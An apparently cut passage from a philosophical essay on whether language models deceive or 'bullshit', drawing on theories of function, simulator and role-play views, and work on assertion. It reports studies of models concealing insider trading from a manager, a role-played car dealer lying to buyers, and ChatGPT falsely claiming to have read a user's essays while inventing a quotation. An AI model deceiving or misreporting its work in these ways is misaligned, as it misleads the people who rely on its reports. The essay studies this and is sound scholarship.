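William Harvey wrote in 1616 that the heart's chief function is to pump blood through the arteries to the ends of the body. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* includes this among its early examples, and philosophers still use the heart to test their accounts of function. Pumping blood is the heart's function, while its thumping sound is a side effect, even though every healthy heart makes it. A failing heart still has the function of pumping, which is why a doctor can say that it is failing.

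Critics who say a language model is designed to deceive have to show that fooling people is part of its function, as pumping blood is part of the heart's, rather than a side effect like the sound the heart makes. To say that the model's falsehoods are part of the design, they also have to show that the falsehoods aren't malfunctions, like the weak beats of a failing heart.

In 1973 the philosopher Larry Wright proposed a test of function that applies to both organs and tools. A thing's function is to do Z if the thing is there because it does Z, and Z happens because the thing is there. Animals have hearts because hearts pump blood, and their blood moves because they have hearts. Hearts also make a sound, but animals don't have hearts because of the sound, so making it is not the heart's function.

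The same test applies to a base model's weights, the parameters that training adjusts. Each weight has its value because that value helped the model give a high probability to the tokens that people actually wrote. Fooling a reader cannot be part of the explanation, because training involved no reader to fool. If everyone had become impossible to fool the day after the developers finished collecting the text, training would have produced the same weights. Any later success at fooling people is therefore a side effect, like the sound of the heart.

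This seems to me a decisive objection to the claim that imitation training by itself selects for deception. The objection doesn't apply to companies that turn a model into a product, since they do have an audience. Schliesser argues that companies that make systems seem like persons are copying natural selection. When even a crude pair of eyes follows people around a room, they react as though someone were looking, and engineers have long used such reactions to make gadgets feel friendly. If a company tries several versions of a chatbot on the public and keeps the one that people most readily treat as a person, by Wright's test the product is there partly because it seems to be a person.

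How far this goes depends on why the version was selected. People may enjoy a chatty assistant while knowing that it is software. In that case the company selected it for being pleasant, and the occasional user's belief that there is somebody inside is a side effect. A companion app would be different if it earned more money because its users falsely believed that someone loved them. Companies also had reasons for using next-token prediction that have nothing to do with seeming human. Pachocki, for instance, values it as the source of the intelligence that later training uses.

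Wright's test has a well-known flaw that makes the charge of deception look stronger than it is. Christopher Boorse objected in 1976 that a scientist might notice a leak in a hose carrying chlorine and pass out from the gas before he could fix it. The leak is still there because it knocked him out, and knocking him out is a result of the leak. By Wright's test, the leak's function is therefore to knock people out, which is absurd.

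Plausible falsehoods can survive in a chatbot in much the same way. Testers catch the clumsy ones and developers train them away, while the convincing ones stay because nobody noticed them. By Wright's test, the function of the remaining falsehoods would then be to escape notice. This is worrying and may well happen, but the falsehoods would be no more designed to escape notice than the hole in the hose was designed to leak.

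### Selection, and falsehoods as failures

Ruth Millikan's account of function, from the 1980s, avoids the problem of the leaking hose by requiring a history of copying. A thing's function is whatever earlier things of its kind did that explains why they were copied. The hose's leak wasn't copied from earlier leaks, so it has no function. A heart has the function of pumping because earlier hearts kept animals alive by pumping, and it keeps that function even when it can no longer pump. Philosophers call such views selected-effects accounts, and *Rethinking Biological Functions* notes that they can appeal to forms of selection other than evolution.

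It is debatable whether training a neural network counts as selection. A breeder chooses which of many animals will reproduce, whereas the usual training method keeps one set of weights and repeatedly makes small changes calculated to reduce the loss. If that is too unlike selection, the comparison with breeding fails, and so does the argument from selection to a hidden aim. If it is similar enough, then training selected for lower loss on human text, and the function of the weights is to match that text, not to fool anyone.

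The account does support the critics on falsehoods. By its standard, the base model in the Canberra example malfunctions if it answers "Perth" or gives "Canberra" a probability of 99%, but not if it answers "Sydney". So, at least for base models, those who say that false statements are simply malfunctions are wrong about some of them.

Millikan also held that a thing can have a function it doesn't usually perform. Very few sperm fertilise an egg, but that is still what sperm are for. This weakens arguments from success rates on both sides, since a model could be right nine times in ten without having the function of being right, or have that function and usually be wrong.

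Millikan applied her theory to language as well as to organs, which Hicks and colleagues do not discuss. She argued that people keep using indicative sentences because these give hearers true beliefs often enough for hearers to keep believing them. Conveying truths is therefore part of what such sentences are for, whoever or whatever produces them. On this view, "The capital of Australia is Sydney" fails at that function even when a base model succeeds as a predictor by producing it. So a selected-effects theorist can't infer the function of a model's words directly from the function of its weights.

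### Parts of systems and plans for users

Robert Cummins (1975) argued in *Functional Analysis* that the function of a part is the contribution it makes to some capacity of the system that contains it. The heart's function, for example, explains how the body circulates blood. It doesn't explain why animals have hearts, and Cummins thought philosophers had been mistaken to use functions for that kind of explanation.

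He granted that tools are a special case. If someone asks why a sundial has an upright piece, "because its shadow shows the time" is a good answer, because it gives the maker's reason for putting it there. But he then imagined a sundial formed by accident. An ancient building collapsed, a stone fragment stuck upright in a mosaic, and the local people have used it to tell the time for centuries. Telling the time is now the fragment's function, although no one put it there for that purpose. He wrote that standard use can give a thing a function, just as a stone becomes a sharpener if someone regularly sharpens knives on it.

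On this account, the weights can have a different function in each system that contains them. They supply probabilities in a program that completes text, and they help to fool the victims in a fraud that sends affectionate messages to lonely people. Even the sound of the heart has a function if the system includes a doctor and a stethoscope. The account can describe a language model's part in deception quite accurately, but it can't support the words "by design", because a fragment that nobody designed passes the test as easily as a sundial. It also handles failure badly, because Cummins tied a part's function to what the part is capable of doing, which implies that a stopped heart no longer has the function of pumping.

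*Technical Functions* (2010), by Wybo Houkes and Pieter Vermaas, bases its account of functions on designers and users, starting from use plans. A use plan is a series of actions by which someone can reach a goal with an object, such as filling a kettle, switching it on and waiting. In their view, designing is largely working out such a plan and telling users about it. A function is a capacity that makes the plan work, and people who ascribe the function need good reasons to believe that the object has that capacity.

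The plan for using a base model published for research is to give it text and study or adapt what it predicts, which doesn't involve fooling anyone. The usual plan for using a chatbot is to type a question, read the answer and rely on it. That plan works for factual questions only if the answers are mostly true, so giving true answers is one of the product's functions. "Sydney" is then a malfunction of the product, even if the base model inside it is working normally. Hicks and colleagues mention that companies want chatbots to replace search engines and assist doctors, where accuracy matters. If those are the plans, it is hard to maintain that the product is designed only to be convincing.

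They could reply that a company can't give its product a function just by advertising it. The seller of a sugar pill may have a plan for curing colds with it, but nobody has good reason to think the plan will work. ChatGPT was in a similar position for some tasks in 2023, when it invented court cases that a lawyer cited in a brief. The serious charge would then be against the company, for selling its customers a capacity that the product didn't have.

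Users make plans of their own. If a student asks for an essay to hand in as their own work, the plan works because the model's writing can pass for a student's. Relative to this plan, the function of the essay is to fool the marker. The same model can also explain photosynthesis to another student who doesn't want to fool anyone.

The table gives the answers to a single question, whether fooling people is a function.

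| Account | The weights of a base model | The product a company releases | Text that a user passes off as human work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wright | No, they are there because they predict text | Partly, if it is on sale because people take it for a person | Yes, the user has it because it passes |
| Selected effects | No, training selected for matching text | Only if the company selected versions for this effect | Yes, if the text takes its function from the user's intention |
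| Causal role | Only inside a system that fools people | Only inside a system that fools people | Yes, it contributes to the deception |
| Use plans | No | Not under the usual plan, but yes for a product meant for impersonation | Yes, relative to the user's plan |

The accounts disagree about a good deal, but they all imply that next-token training alone does not give the weights the function of fooling people. The charge is stronger when people's purposes are involved, and strongest against a user who wants the text in order to deceive. Hicks and colleagues' fallback claim, that somebody along the line is trying to deceive the reader, is therefore true in many cases but not all, and where it is true, the deceiver is a person.

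### Routledge's defence of ChatGPT

Andrew Routledge, a political theorist at Liverpool, also uses work by Wright and by Houkes and Vermaas to distinguish senses of function. In *Has the world gone botshit crazy?* (2025), he argues that the replies by Fisher, by Tigard, and by Gunkel and Coghlan either miss Hicks and colleagues' argument or answer only part of it. He still concludes that Hicks and colleagues' charge has implausible implications and isn't coherent.

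In *ChatGPT is not bullshit*, Routledge (2025) argues briefly, for general readers, that chatbots don't bullshit. He takes Frankfurt's project to be a moral one. Like Tigard, he holds that bullshit needs an ulterior motive, and he adds that without one the concept "loses its moral bite". Someone who rehearses a part in a play or sings a lyric is indifferent to the truth of the words, but nobody calls that bullshit. Chatbots, he says, have no motive that threatens truth either.

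Like the court interpreter, the actor is a counterexample to the claim that indifference alone makes bullshit. The example is weaker against the charge of hard bullshit, because a theatre audience knows it is watching a play. If the actor gave the same speech to strangers at a bus stop and they thought he was describing his own troubles, we would want to know whether he meant them to. This is the question about motive again, and Routledge answers it only for the chatbot. His essay also contains evidence of what people can do with a chatbot: researchers at the University of Reading, he reports, submitted AI-generated work across a range of modules, and 94% of it went undetected and earned marks about half a degree class above the average student's. The markers could be wrong about who wrote the work whether or not the model had a motive.

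He also argues that a model can track truth indirectly. A compass needle responds only to the Earth's magnetic field, yet it helps people find geographic north. Similarly, after "Shakespeare wrote Romeo and", the most probable next word is also the one that makes the sentence true. He says that how well this works depends on the training data and later fine-tuning, but he thinks it is misleading to call the model indifferent to truth.

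The compass comparison fits what the accounts of function show about weights and products. The needle only lines up with the magnetic field, but the whole compass is for finding north, because someone put the needle in a case and marked the directions around it. Similarly, the weights might only match human text, even though the chatbot built around them is for answering questions.

But a navigator can look up the difference between magnetic north and true north on a chart and correct for it, whereas someone who reads "Sydney" has no such guide to where human writers tend to go wrong. The comparison also does little to answer Sparrow and Flenady, who accept that a system's output can track the truth and deny only that it comes from any concern for truth.

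### Deceiving without intending to

Under the traditional definition, deception requires an intention, so a base model deceives only if it has intentions. Some researchers avoid this problem by defining deception by its effects. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021), by Zachary Kenton and colleagues at DeepMind, borrows a definition from biologists who study animal signals. Under this definition, deception occurs when a receiver responds to a signal in a way that benefits the signaller and would be appropriate if the signal meant X, but X is false.

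Some female fireflies meet this definition, whether or not they can intend anything. They copy the flashes that females of another species use to attract mates, and eat the males that come. A male's approach would be appropriate if the flash meant a willing mate, but there is none, and his approach benefits the female that eats him.

Now suppose that a base model samples "Sydney" and a reader believes it. The reader's response would be appropriate if Sydney were the capital, and it isn't. The condition about benefit is harder to meet. A benefit to a trained system is most naturally a lower loss or a higher reward, and the base model gets neither from the reader's mistake. Its training is over, and even during training its loss depended only on the next token in the text. By this standard, "Sydney" is misleading but not deceptive. That could change if the model is later trained on people's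 ratings, because a false answer that pleases a rater earns a reward.

Park and colleagues define deception more loosely, so that it covers any system that regularly leads others into false beliefs while pursuing something other than the truth. They don't require the system to have beliefs or goals of its own. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, considers this definition useful for classifying risks but too coarse to explain why a system produced a given output. It is also unclear what counts as pursuit for a base model. If lowering the loss is enough, then "Sydney" counts as deception, and so does any other common error the model picks up.

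Shkolnikov gives an example of how judging deception by output alone goes wrong. A machine prints whether it will trade on insider information and whether it will admit this to the user, flipping a coin for each. A quarter of the time, it prints that it will trade and won't admit it, which looks like a plan to deceive. But the coins are independent, and the concealment wasn't chosen for its effect on the user. Loading the coins to make this result more common wouldn't make the machine a deceiver either. It also isn't deceptive under Kenton and colleagues' definition, since it gains nothing from anyone's response.

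Shkolnikov prefers to keep intent in the definition of deceit. Under this definition, a system deceives when its output misrepresents information it has and it intends both to mislead the recipient and to achieve an objective, which may come from outside, such as from a prompt. Researchers applying this definition have to look for a mechanism that favours the false answer because it will mislead, so many outputs that look like lies don't count. In one of Shkolnikov's tests, two open-weight models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, read a log and had to say whether it contained more than a certain number of warnings. Even when a model gave the true answer the higher probability, random sampling sometimes picked the false one. Where the sampling settings allowed the false answer, about one response in five was false.

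Another test came closer to finding such a mechanism. The models played Alpha, an automated trader that had received a secret tip about a merger and traded on it. They were then asked whether non-public information had reached Alpha. In some versions the manager, Amy, already knew about the tip, and in others she did not. When she didn't know, the preference for the false answer was 33 percentage points higher in Gemma and 13 points higher in Qwen. The effect depended heavily on the question's wording. It was 59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen with positive wording, but only 8 and 1 with negative wording. Still, unlike a pair of coins, the models gave answers that depended on whether there was anybody to mislead.

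Shkolnikov does not conclude that the models had a deceptive aim of their own. A person who reads out a misleading script may deceive the listener, but the strategy came from whoever wrote the script. A language model's strategy may likewise come from the prompt or its training data. In a further test, most of the strategy came from the instruction. Telling the models to describe the trade as the result of public analysis raised the preference for concealment by 48 points in Gemma and 24 in Qwen, compared with giving them only a motive to conceal the tip.

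Neither model is a pure imitator, because both follow instructions, but an ideal imitator would probably show the same sensitivity to what Amy knows. People with something to hide are more likely to deny it to a manager who hasn't found out, and writers know this when they invent such people. A model that matched human text perfectly would therefore have the trader deny it more often when Amy hadn't found out. It would reproduce a liar's behaviour, including the liar's sensitivity to what the victim knows, without benefiting from the victim's mistake.

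## The case that there is no speaker who could bullshit

When an ideal imitator continues a story about a trader with a secret tip, the trader may lie to his manager, but both are fictional. Some philosophers and AI researchers think that everything a base model produces is like this. In their view, characters in its text make claims, but the model itself puts nothing forward as true, so it cannot lie, deceive or bullshit.

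The phrase "the model said Sydney" conflates three things: the network, the text, and sometimes a character who speaks in the text. The network receives "The capital of Australia is" and outputs probabilities, 0.7 for Canberra and 0.3 for Sydney. In the running example, these are a perfect estimate of what people write, not a claim about Australia. The text exists only after the sampling program has used a random number to choose a token. If the sentence comes from a quiz-show transcript, the contestant who says it is probably sincere, but a speaker in a spy novel may know it is false and be testing whether a stranger really grew up in Melbourne.

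The network does the same kind of work in both cases, and it's hard to find a bullshitter in either. The network produces only probabilities, the random draw has no attitude to anything, and the contestant has made an honest mistake.

### Simulators and their characters

The pseudonymous writer janus gave this view its best-known form in "Simulators", a 2022 essay about OpenAI's GPT models. The essay argues that a system trained only to predict text is a simulator, rather than an agent with a goal or an oracle built to answer questions. The system has learned rules for how texts continue, and a program that applies those rules repeatedly produces simulacra, the people and things that appear in the text.

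Janus compares the rules to the laws of physics. A student who fails a geography exam obeys those laws, but we attribute the wrong answers to the student, not to the laws. Similarly, when GPT simulates a contestant who answers "Sydney", that doesn't show that GPT believes the answer.

Janus also rejects the idea of an actor behind the characters who wants to play each of them well. An agent that wanted to predict text accurately would have a reason to steer conversations towards predictable topics. GPT's training gives it no such reason, because during training it never produces text that could affect what it has to predict next. If this is right, the charge of hard bullshit does not apply to a base model, because there is no performer behind the text whose real aim it could hide.

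The comparison with physics is limited, though, because a network's parameters hold enough information about Australia to make "Canberra" more likely than "Sydney", while the law of gravity holds none. So we can sensibly ask what a network has learned about capitals, even if it isn't a speaker.

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) applies the idea to chatbots, mainly those that run on a base model. The developer of such a chatbot puts a hidden passage before the user's first message. The passage describes a helpful assistant and includes a sample conversation. The base model then continues the whole document, and the user reads the assistant's next line in the script as an answer.

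A base model doesn't settle on one character in advance, whereas an actor usually knows who he is playing. Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A person who plays fairly thinks of an object and sticks to it. A chatbot only produces answers that fit its earlier ones, without ever picking an object. If the user gives up and asks what the object was, the chatbot may name a teapot. If the user regenerates that reply, it may name a lamp, which fits the earlier answers just as well. Shanahan and colleagues conclude that "it is role-play all the way down" and compare the model to an improviser, because its characters are as unsettled as the object in the game.

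### Three kinds of false statement

People may say false things in good faith, to deceive someone, or just because they have a habit of making things up. Shanahan and colleagues think that only making things up applies literally to a chatbot, because good faith requires beliefs and deception requires intentions. But a chatbot can play characters who have beliefs and intentions, so all three kinds of falsehood can appear in its text.

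Their example of good faith is a model whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup. When asked who the current champions are, it answers "France", who won in 2018. A helpful and knowledgeable person would have said the same in 2018, and the model is playing such a person.

Their example of deception is a base model prompted to sell cars for more than they are worth. One buyer knows the car's mileage but not its age, and the other knows its age but not its mileage. To play a crooked dealer well, the model has to misstate the age to the first buyer and the mileage to the second.

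They also propose telling the three apart without looking inside the model, by generating the answer many times from the same starting text. If the model is making things up, the answers will differ widely in meaning. If it is playing someone who is sincerely mistaken, they will nearly all agree. A deceptive character's answers may agree as well, so the tester has to ask again in a different setting. For example, a tester who plays both buyers in turn will catch the dealer giving two ages for the same car.

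The proposal works less well on the Canberra example. Ten samples will include both cities about 97% of the time, so by this test the model appears to be making things up, even though nobody invented either answer. The answers vary because the people who wrote the training text disagreed, and each of them may have been sincere. A careful tester could notice that the model gives only two answers, whereas an invented date of birth might be different every time. The result also depends on the sampling settings. If the program always picks the most likely token, an invented date will repeat exactly and look like a sincere mistake.

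The test for deception has a similar problem. A base model may give different answers in different settings because it is imitating different people, none of whom is lying. It may call a whale a fish when it continues a medieval bestiary and a mammal when it continues a biology textbook.

The role-play account is a good defence against the charge of deceit but a much weaker one against the charge of bullshit. Shanahan and colleagues call making things up "a natural mode" for a chatbot that has had no fine-tuning, and it is the only kind of falsehood they attribute to the chatbot itself as well as to its characters. Making things up without malice or deliberation is close to what Hicks and colleagues mean by soft bullshit. To strengthen the defence against that charge, the account's defenders would have to show that making things up also requires a speaker.

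### Whether a model can assert

Philosophers who argue that a language model is not a speaker, and so could not bullshit, usually argue that it cannot assert anything. Asserting something means putting it forward as true and taking responsibility for it, so producing a sentence in the indicative is not enough.

Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, treats assertion as a way of passing on knowledge by giving one's word. In the central cases, the speaker considers what the hearer wants to find out and tries to get it right for them. Almotahari calls this attitude discursive respect, and argues that people in a joint conversation owe it to anyone who shows it to them. You owe a friend an explanation if you walk away while they are mid-sentence, but you owe a chatbot nothing if you close the browser tab while it is mid-sentence. Almotahari concludes that the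 chatbot can't have been showing you discursive respect, and that without the capacity for it, the chatbot can't assert.

Almotahari doubts that language models understand how truth ought to govern what people say. A bullshitter at least understands this, so by this reasoning even the word "bullshitter" may be "overly charitable".

The browser tab example is persuasive, but I think it is weaker evidence than the argument needs. We may feel free to close the tab because we already believe nobody is there. In that case, the feeling results from the belief and can't also be evidence for it.

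Other philosophers think machines do make assertions. Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller, whom Almotahari quotes, ask why an airport loudspeaker announcement should count as an assertion when an employee makes it but not when a computer does. Passengers learn the same thing either way. Almotahari replies that they may learn from the computer as they learn from a reliable clock, which indicates the time without telling anyone anything.

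An airport loudspeaker is a poor analogy for a base model. The airport vouches for its announcements, whoever or whatever produces them, and passengers sent to the wrong gate know to blame the airport. When a researcher samples a sentence from a base model just to see what comes out, no one vouches for that sentence.

Some recent experiments bear on whether models grasp what asserting something requires of a speaker. The sentence "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" can be true, since it often rains without people knowing. Yet nobody can sensibly assert it, because asserting that it is raining presents the speaker as believing it. This is Moore's paradox, named after the philosopher G. E. Moore. *Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 200 such sentences, asking whether statements by a speaker named Robin made sense.

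Taken together, the models accepted these sentences less often than ordinary ones and more often than outright contradictions, as people do. Their answers also depended on whether Robin was asserting anything. In one version, a teacher has Robin read a sentence aloud from a worksheet and then add a comment. This raised acceptance of the odd sentences by 53 percentage points when the models reasoned before answering and by 40 when they did not. For ordinary sentences, the increases were 6 and 15 points.

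Zheng and colleagues then checked whether the models based these judgements on what a speaker would say. Suppose Robin's evidence shows rain, but she stubbornly believes it is dry. Asked what they would say in her position, the models would say only that it isn't raining. But when given the odd sentence and asked who might say it, they chose such a person. Many of their written reasoning steps named Moore. The researchers conclude that the models learned the paradox as a fact about sentences, not as a requirement on speakers.

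We would expect this result from a system that had been trained on a good deal of philosophy and had never had to stand by a claim. It doesn't prove that the system asserts nothing, because the experiment measured how models judge Robin's sentences, not what they do when they produce their own. A philosophy student who quotes Moore in an exam can still make assertions elsewhere, and the same could be true of a model.

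### Chatting as make-believe

Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, explains how people can hold long and useful conversations with chatbots if nobody is speaking. He argues that they are playing a game of make-believe. On most theories of meaning, he argues, a chatbot's output is literally meaningless, because the program has no intention to communicate, doesn't follow conventions as speakers do, and may not be connected in the right way to the things its words seem to name. But the output can still be meaningful within the game, as a prop that leads the user to imagine somebody talking, just as a doll leads children to imagine a baby.

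A prop needs no intention behind it. Mallory borrows an example from the philosopher Kendall Walton, in which natural cracks in a rock spell out the story of the three bears. Hikers could enjoy the story even though nobody had told it.

Mallory uses the idea to reinterpret a famous episode from the history of chatbots. In the 1960s, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a simple program that played a psychotherapist by turning people's statements into questions. His secretary, who had watched him build it, began a conversation with it and soon asked him to leave the room. Weizenbaum thought the program had induced delusional thinking. Mallory thinks it more likely that she knew it was a program, just as someone who cries at a play knows it is a play, and that she didn't want a colleague reading what she typed about her private life.

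Make-believe can also teach people about the real world. A pocket calculator doesn't intend to tell anyone that one and one make two, but we treat the marks on its screen as an answer and learn from them because they reliably match correct arithmetic. Mallory calls what we get from chatbots quasi-testimony and says that how far to trust it depends on how each program works.

Fictionalism seems to answer the bullshit charge only when the user is playing for fun. A novelist isn't bullshitting, and neither is a doll, but people use a calculator to get true answers. If it shows the wrong sum, claiming that the sum was part of a game doesn't excuse the error.

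It also requires the user to know there is a game. Mallory accepts that some people are deluded, such as those who argue with a bot on social media believing it is a person. Friend and Goffin, in *Chatbot-fictionalism and empathetic AI*, discuss the same approach to chatbots that respond to people's emotions. Critics fear that users who react to these chatbots as they would to a person will become dependent on them.

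In 2025, the writer Amanda Guinzburg published a conversation with ChatGPT that shows how hard it can be to leave the game. Stone and Stojnić analyse it at length in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026). Guinzburg was choosing some of her essays to send to a literary agent, and gave ChatGPT links to them. It called the first one "stunning", although it hadn't retrieved the text. Later she asked whether it was actually reading the essays. ChatGPT replied that it was reading "every word", and quoted a line about Instagram that she had never written. She was asking about the real world, but ChatGPT was still answering as the attentive editor it had been playing.

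Stone and Stojnić also reject the premise that the text is meaningless. They hold that words get their meanings from the conventions of a language, so "Madrid is the capital of Spain" is true when a chatbot outputs it, even if the chatbot has no mind and means nothing by it. We could call an invented quotation a mistake only if its words had their ordinary meaning. This seems right to me, and it limits what the absence of a speaker can excuse. If nobody was speaking to Guinzburg, nobody lied to her, but the sentence about reading every word was still false and she had reason to believe it.

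When a user complained, ChatGPT agreed that she was right to be frustrated and said it owed her an honest response. *Chatbot apologies* (2025) argues that a chatbot couldn't apologise even if it could assert, because it lacks first-person beliefs and uses "I" only because the word is common in its training text.

### Whether a model could care

David Gunkel and Simon Coghlan (2025) agree with Hicks and colleagues that language models produce bullshit, but object to their reasons. According to Wyatt, one of Gunkel and Coghlan's objections is that models fine-tuned for correctness seem to track the truth, so calling them wholly indifferent to it is misleading. This objection doesn't apply to a base model, which has had no fine-tuning.

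Another objection does apply to base models. A human bullshitter could have cared whether a claim was true, but it is highly contentious whether a language model could. The blog post *Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?* says, "It doesn't care, because it cannot care," and compares calling a model indifferent to truth to calling a mathematical function indifferent to its output.

Hicks and colleagues can answer that "indifferent" also has a thinner sense. We can call the sea indifferent to the sailors on it without supposing that it could have been fond of them. In this sense the log loss, and perhaps the model, is indifferent to truth. But Frankfurt faulted the bullshitter for not caring about the truth when he should have. The thin sense drops that criticism, which is most of the reason for choosing such a rude word.

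Gunkel and Coghlan also object that if everything a model produces is bullshit, then calling a particular answer bullshit gives no reason to treat it differently from any other.

I find this less convincing. A verdict on a process can be informative without separating correct outputs from incorrect ones, because people learn from it which process not to rely on. If a station clock has stopped, "that clock has stopped" applies equally to every reading it gives, including the two correct ones each day, and it is the most useful thing a traveller could learn about the clock. The comparison fails in one respect, because a stopped clock's readings carry no information about the time, while a model that answers "Canberra" seven times in ten does carry some information about Australia.

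### Judging the sentence

Gunkel and Coghlan prefer to judge the output without considering the speaker, by looking for flaws in the text such as falsity, exaggeration, bad logic and false profundity. Florian Cova (2024) had already defined bullshit in this way, and Wyatt takes that definition as a starting point.

In Cova's example, a tourist called Shane points at a line on a French menu and asks what the dish is. The waiter calls it "the Prince of the Seas" and promises a sauce of the fruits of Provence. Shane orders it and gets sardines in oil. The description is bullshit, but whoever wrote the menu cared about accuracy up to a point, since an experienced diner could guess what was on the plate.

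Cova concludes that bullshit is whatever looks more valuable than it is. On his definition, an assertion is bullshit if it seems to make an interesting contribution to some inquiry, but a minimally competent inquirer who looked closer would find it much less interesting. A contribution is interesting if it gives a surprising or illuminating answer to a question that matters to the people asking it. A minimally competent inquirer understands the words, can spot an obvious fallacy and knows what most people in the community know. Looking closer means working out what the assertion means and checking it against information that is easy to find.

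In Wyatt's simpler version, an assertion offered as a contribution to an inquiry is bullshit if it doesn't further any of the inquiry's aims.

Wyatt tests this on two cases. In one, a philosopher asks ChatGPT for five articles from the last ten years on deflationary theories of truth, which hold that calling a claim true adds little to making it. ChatGPT supplies a plausible list, but a search shows that none of the articles exists. The list is bullshit on both definitions, because it looked helpful but didn't help the philosopher find anything to read. The other case is the useful referee report, in which Claude found real flaws in a draft. The report isn't bullshit, because it led to a better article.

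The simpler definition gives odd results for mixed answers. If one of the five articles had been real, the list would have furthered the philosopher's aim a little, and so would not have been bullshit as a whole. Applying the definition to each entry would be better.

A more serious problem is that both definitions fail to distinguish bullshit from honest error. A tired teacher who mistakenly tells a pupil that Australia's capital is Sydney doesn't further the pupil's inquiry, and anyone with an atlas could find this out. By either definition, the teacher's answer is bullshit. Frankfurt introduced his concept largely to separate cases like this from the speech of people who don't care whether what they say is true.

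Wyatt restores some of the difference by defining bullshitting separately from bullshit. Something is bullshitting if it is carrying out a process that produces bullshit more often than not. An honest teacher who rarely makes mistakes isn't bullshitting. Neither is the base model in the Canberra example, which gets the answer wrong only three times in ten.

Whether a model is bullshitting can depend on the question, even for the same model. Wyatt imagines a model trained only on medical articles, and trained to answer everything, that is asked for the birth year of Sally Hemings, a woman enslaved by Thomas Jefferson. It has no relevant information, so it is disposed to produce bullshit. A model trained on a large collection of early American history would probably get the year right. People can therefore test the charge for one kind of question at a time.

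However, both definitions are about assertions, so they still can't apply to a base model's output if the model asserts nothing. The obvious fix is to apply them instead to sentences that somebody uses to contribute to an inquiry. "Sydney" would then be bullshit when a pupil copies it from the model's output into an essay on Australia, but not when a researcher samples and deletes it.

### Who answers for the text

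Someone can accept that a model's text has no speaker and still object strongly to it. *LLM-generated text is not testimony*, a 2025 essay on the forum LessWrong, describes a model's sentence as "said by no one, to no one, for no reason". When people assert things, they risk some of their reputation, and others can question them, track how often they are right and hold their mistakes against them. None of this applies to a model's text. The essay concludes that people shouldn't publish such text as if someone had written it, and that those who do can't excuse its errors by saying that it was only a model's output.

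False text can be more harmful when it has no speaker, because a reader who mistakes a sampled sentence for someone's considered view will trust it as if a person were accountable for it.

A character's lies can also do as much damage as anyone else's. The two buyers who overpay a fictional dealer for a car lose real money, and Shanahan and colleagues accept that learning the model was only playing a role would be little consolation to the buyers. The real deceiver in that example is the person who wrote the prompt. He intends the buyers to believe something false, and he uses the model to deceive them much as he might use a forged service record.

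The harder case is a company that puts a base model behind a prompt describing a knowledgeable assistant and invites the public to ask it questions. Perhaps nobody at the company wants customers to believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia. But the company offers the model's text as answers, as the airport offers its announcements, so it is reasonable to treat the company as having vouched for them. If it never checked how often the answers were true, it has shown the indifference to truth that Frankfurt complained about, and the people who run the company, unlike the network, could have cared.

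## The case that prediction tracks the world and falsehood is a shortfall

Some AI researchers think the best answer to the charge of bullshit is that a base model can predict text well only by learning a good deal about the world, because what people write depends partly on how the world is. This argument doesn't depend on whether anyone is speaking in the model's text. On this view, a false statement shows that the model hasn't learned enough yet, and better prediction would tend to remove it.

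The companion website to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives a medical example on its page *Aren't AIs only able to parrot back what humans say?* A doctor's notes say that a patient became confused and began to shake on the third day in hospital. The notes then describe the ammonia level in the patient's blood, and the next word could be "elevated" or "normal". The doctor simply wrote down the result, but a model in training has to guess it from the rest of the notes.

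Suppose the model gives "elevated" a probability of 70% and "normal" 20%, and the doctor wrote "normal". The model's loss is 1.61 nats, where it would have been 0.36 for "elevated", and training shifts its parameters slightly to make "normal" more likely. Both words sound right, so a model that had learned only how medical notes sound could do no better than guess from how often each word appears in such places. It would keep incurring losses that some knowledge of the liver would prevent.

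This is a good reply to the claim that next-token prediction trains a model merely to sound right. The penalty depends on the exact word in each report, which a model can't predict from style alone.

In March 2023 Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that predicting the next token well means understanding "the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token". He made the same general claim that month to Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, in a conversation transcribed as *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023). He called text "a projection of the world" and gave the example of a detective novel in which the detective announces the murderer's name on the last page. He argued that a reader has to have solved the case to predict that name.

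The murder in the novel never happened, so the reader has to work out the author's plan. A predictor does better by modelling whatever the text depended on, which differs from text to text. In the hospital example, it was the ammonia in somebody's blood. When people write that Sydney is the capital of Australia, it is a common mistake.

### Predicting a text can be harder than writing it

Yudkowsky (2023) argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that a model trained on human writing can learn to do things that human writers don't know how to do.

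He suggests that the internet probably contains a list of products of two prime numbers, each followed by the primes themselves. One line might read "8633, 89, 97". Whoever wrote that line picked 89 and 97 and multiplied them, but a model predicts the text from left to right, so it has to factor 8633 to predict the 89. A model that gives each of the 21 two-digit primes an equal chance has a loss of 3.04 nats on the 89, while a model that can factor the number has a loss near zero.

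Factoring a product of primes hundreds of digits long takes vastly more work than multiplying the primes, and Yudkowsky did not expect GPT to manage it. But he argued that a model's loss would keep falling as it got better at factoring, long after it could factor better than the person who typed the list.

He makes the same point with hashes. A hash function turns text into a string of gibberish and is easy to run forwards but very hard to reverse. Anyone can choose a password, compute its hash and post the two together. If the hash comes first, the predictor has to crack it to know what follows. More ordinary examples are the results section of a scientific paper, which reports what an experiment found, and a news story about an event nobody could have foreseen.

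In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models learn to work backwards like this, using data simple enough to check. They began with a row of 32 random cells, each on or off, and applied a fixed rule four times. The rule sets each cell according to its own state and those of its two neighbours. The program that made the data had the whole starting row, but the language model had to predict the final row with the first few starting cells hidden.

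The model's loss fell to the lowest possible value, one bit for each hidden cell. The computation needed to reach it grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells. This is what would happen if the model, unlike the program that made the data, were trying every combination and discarding those that didn't fit the output so far.

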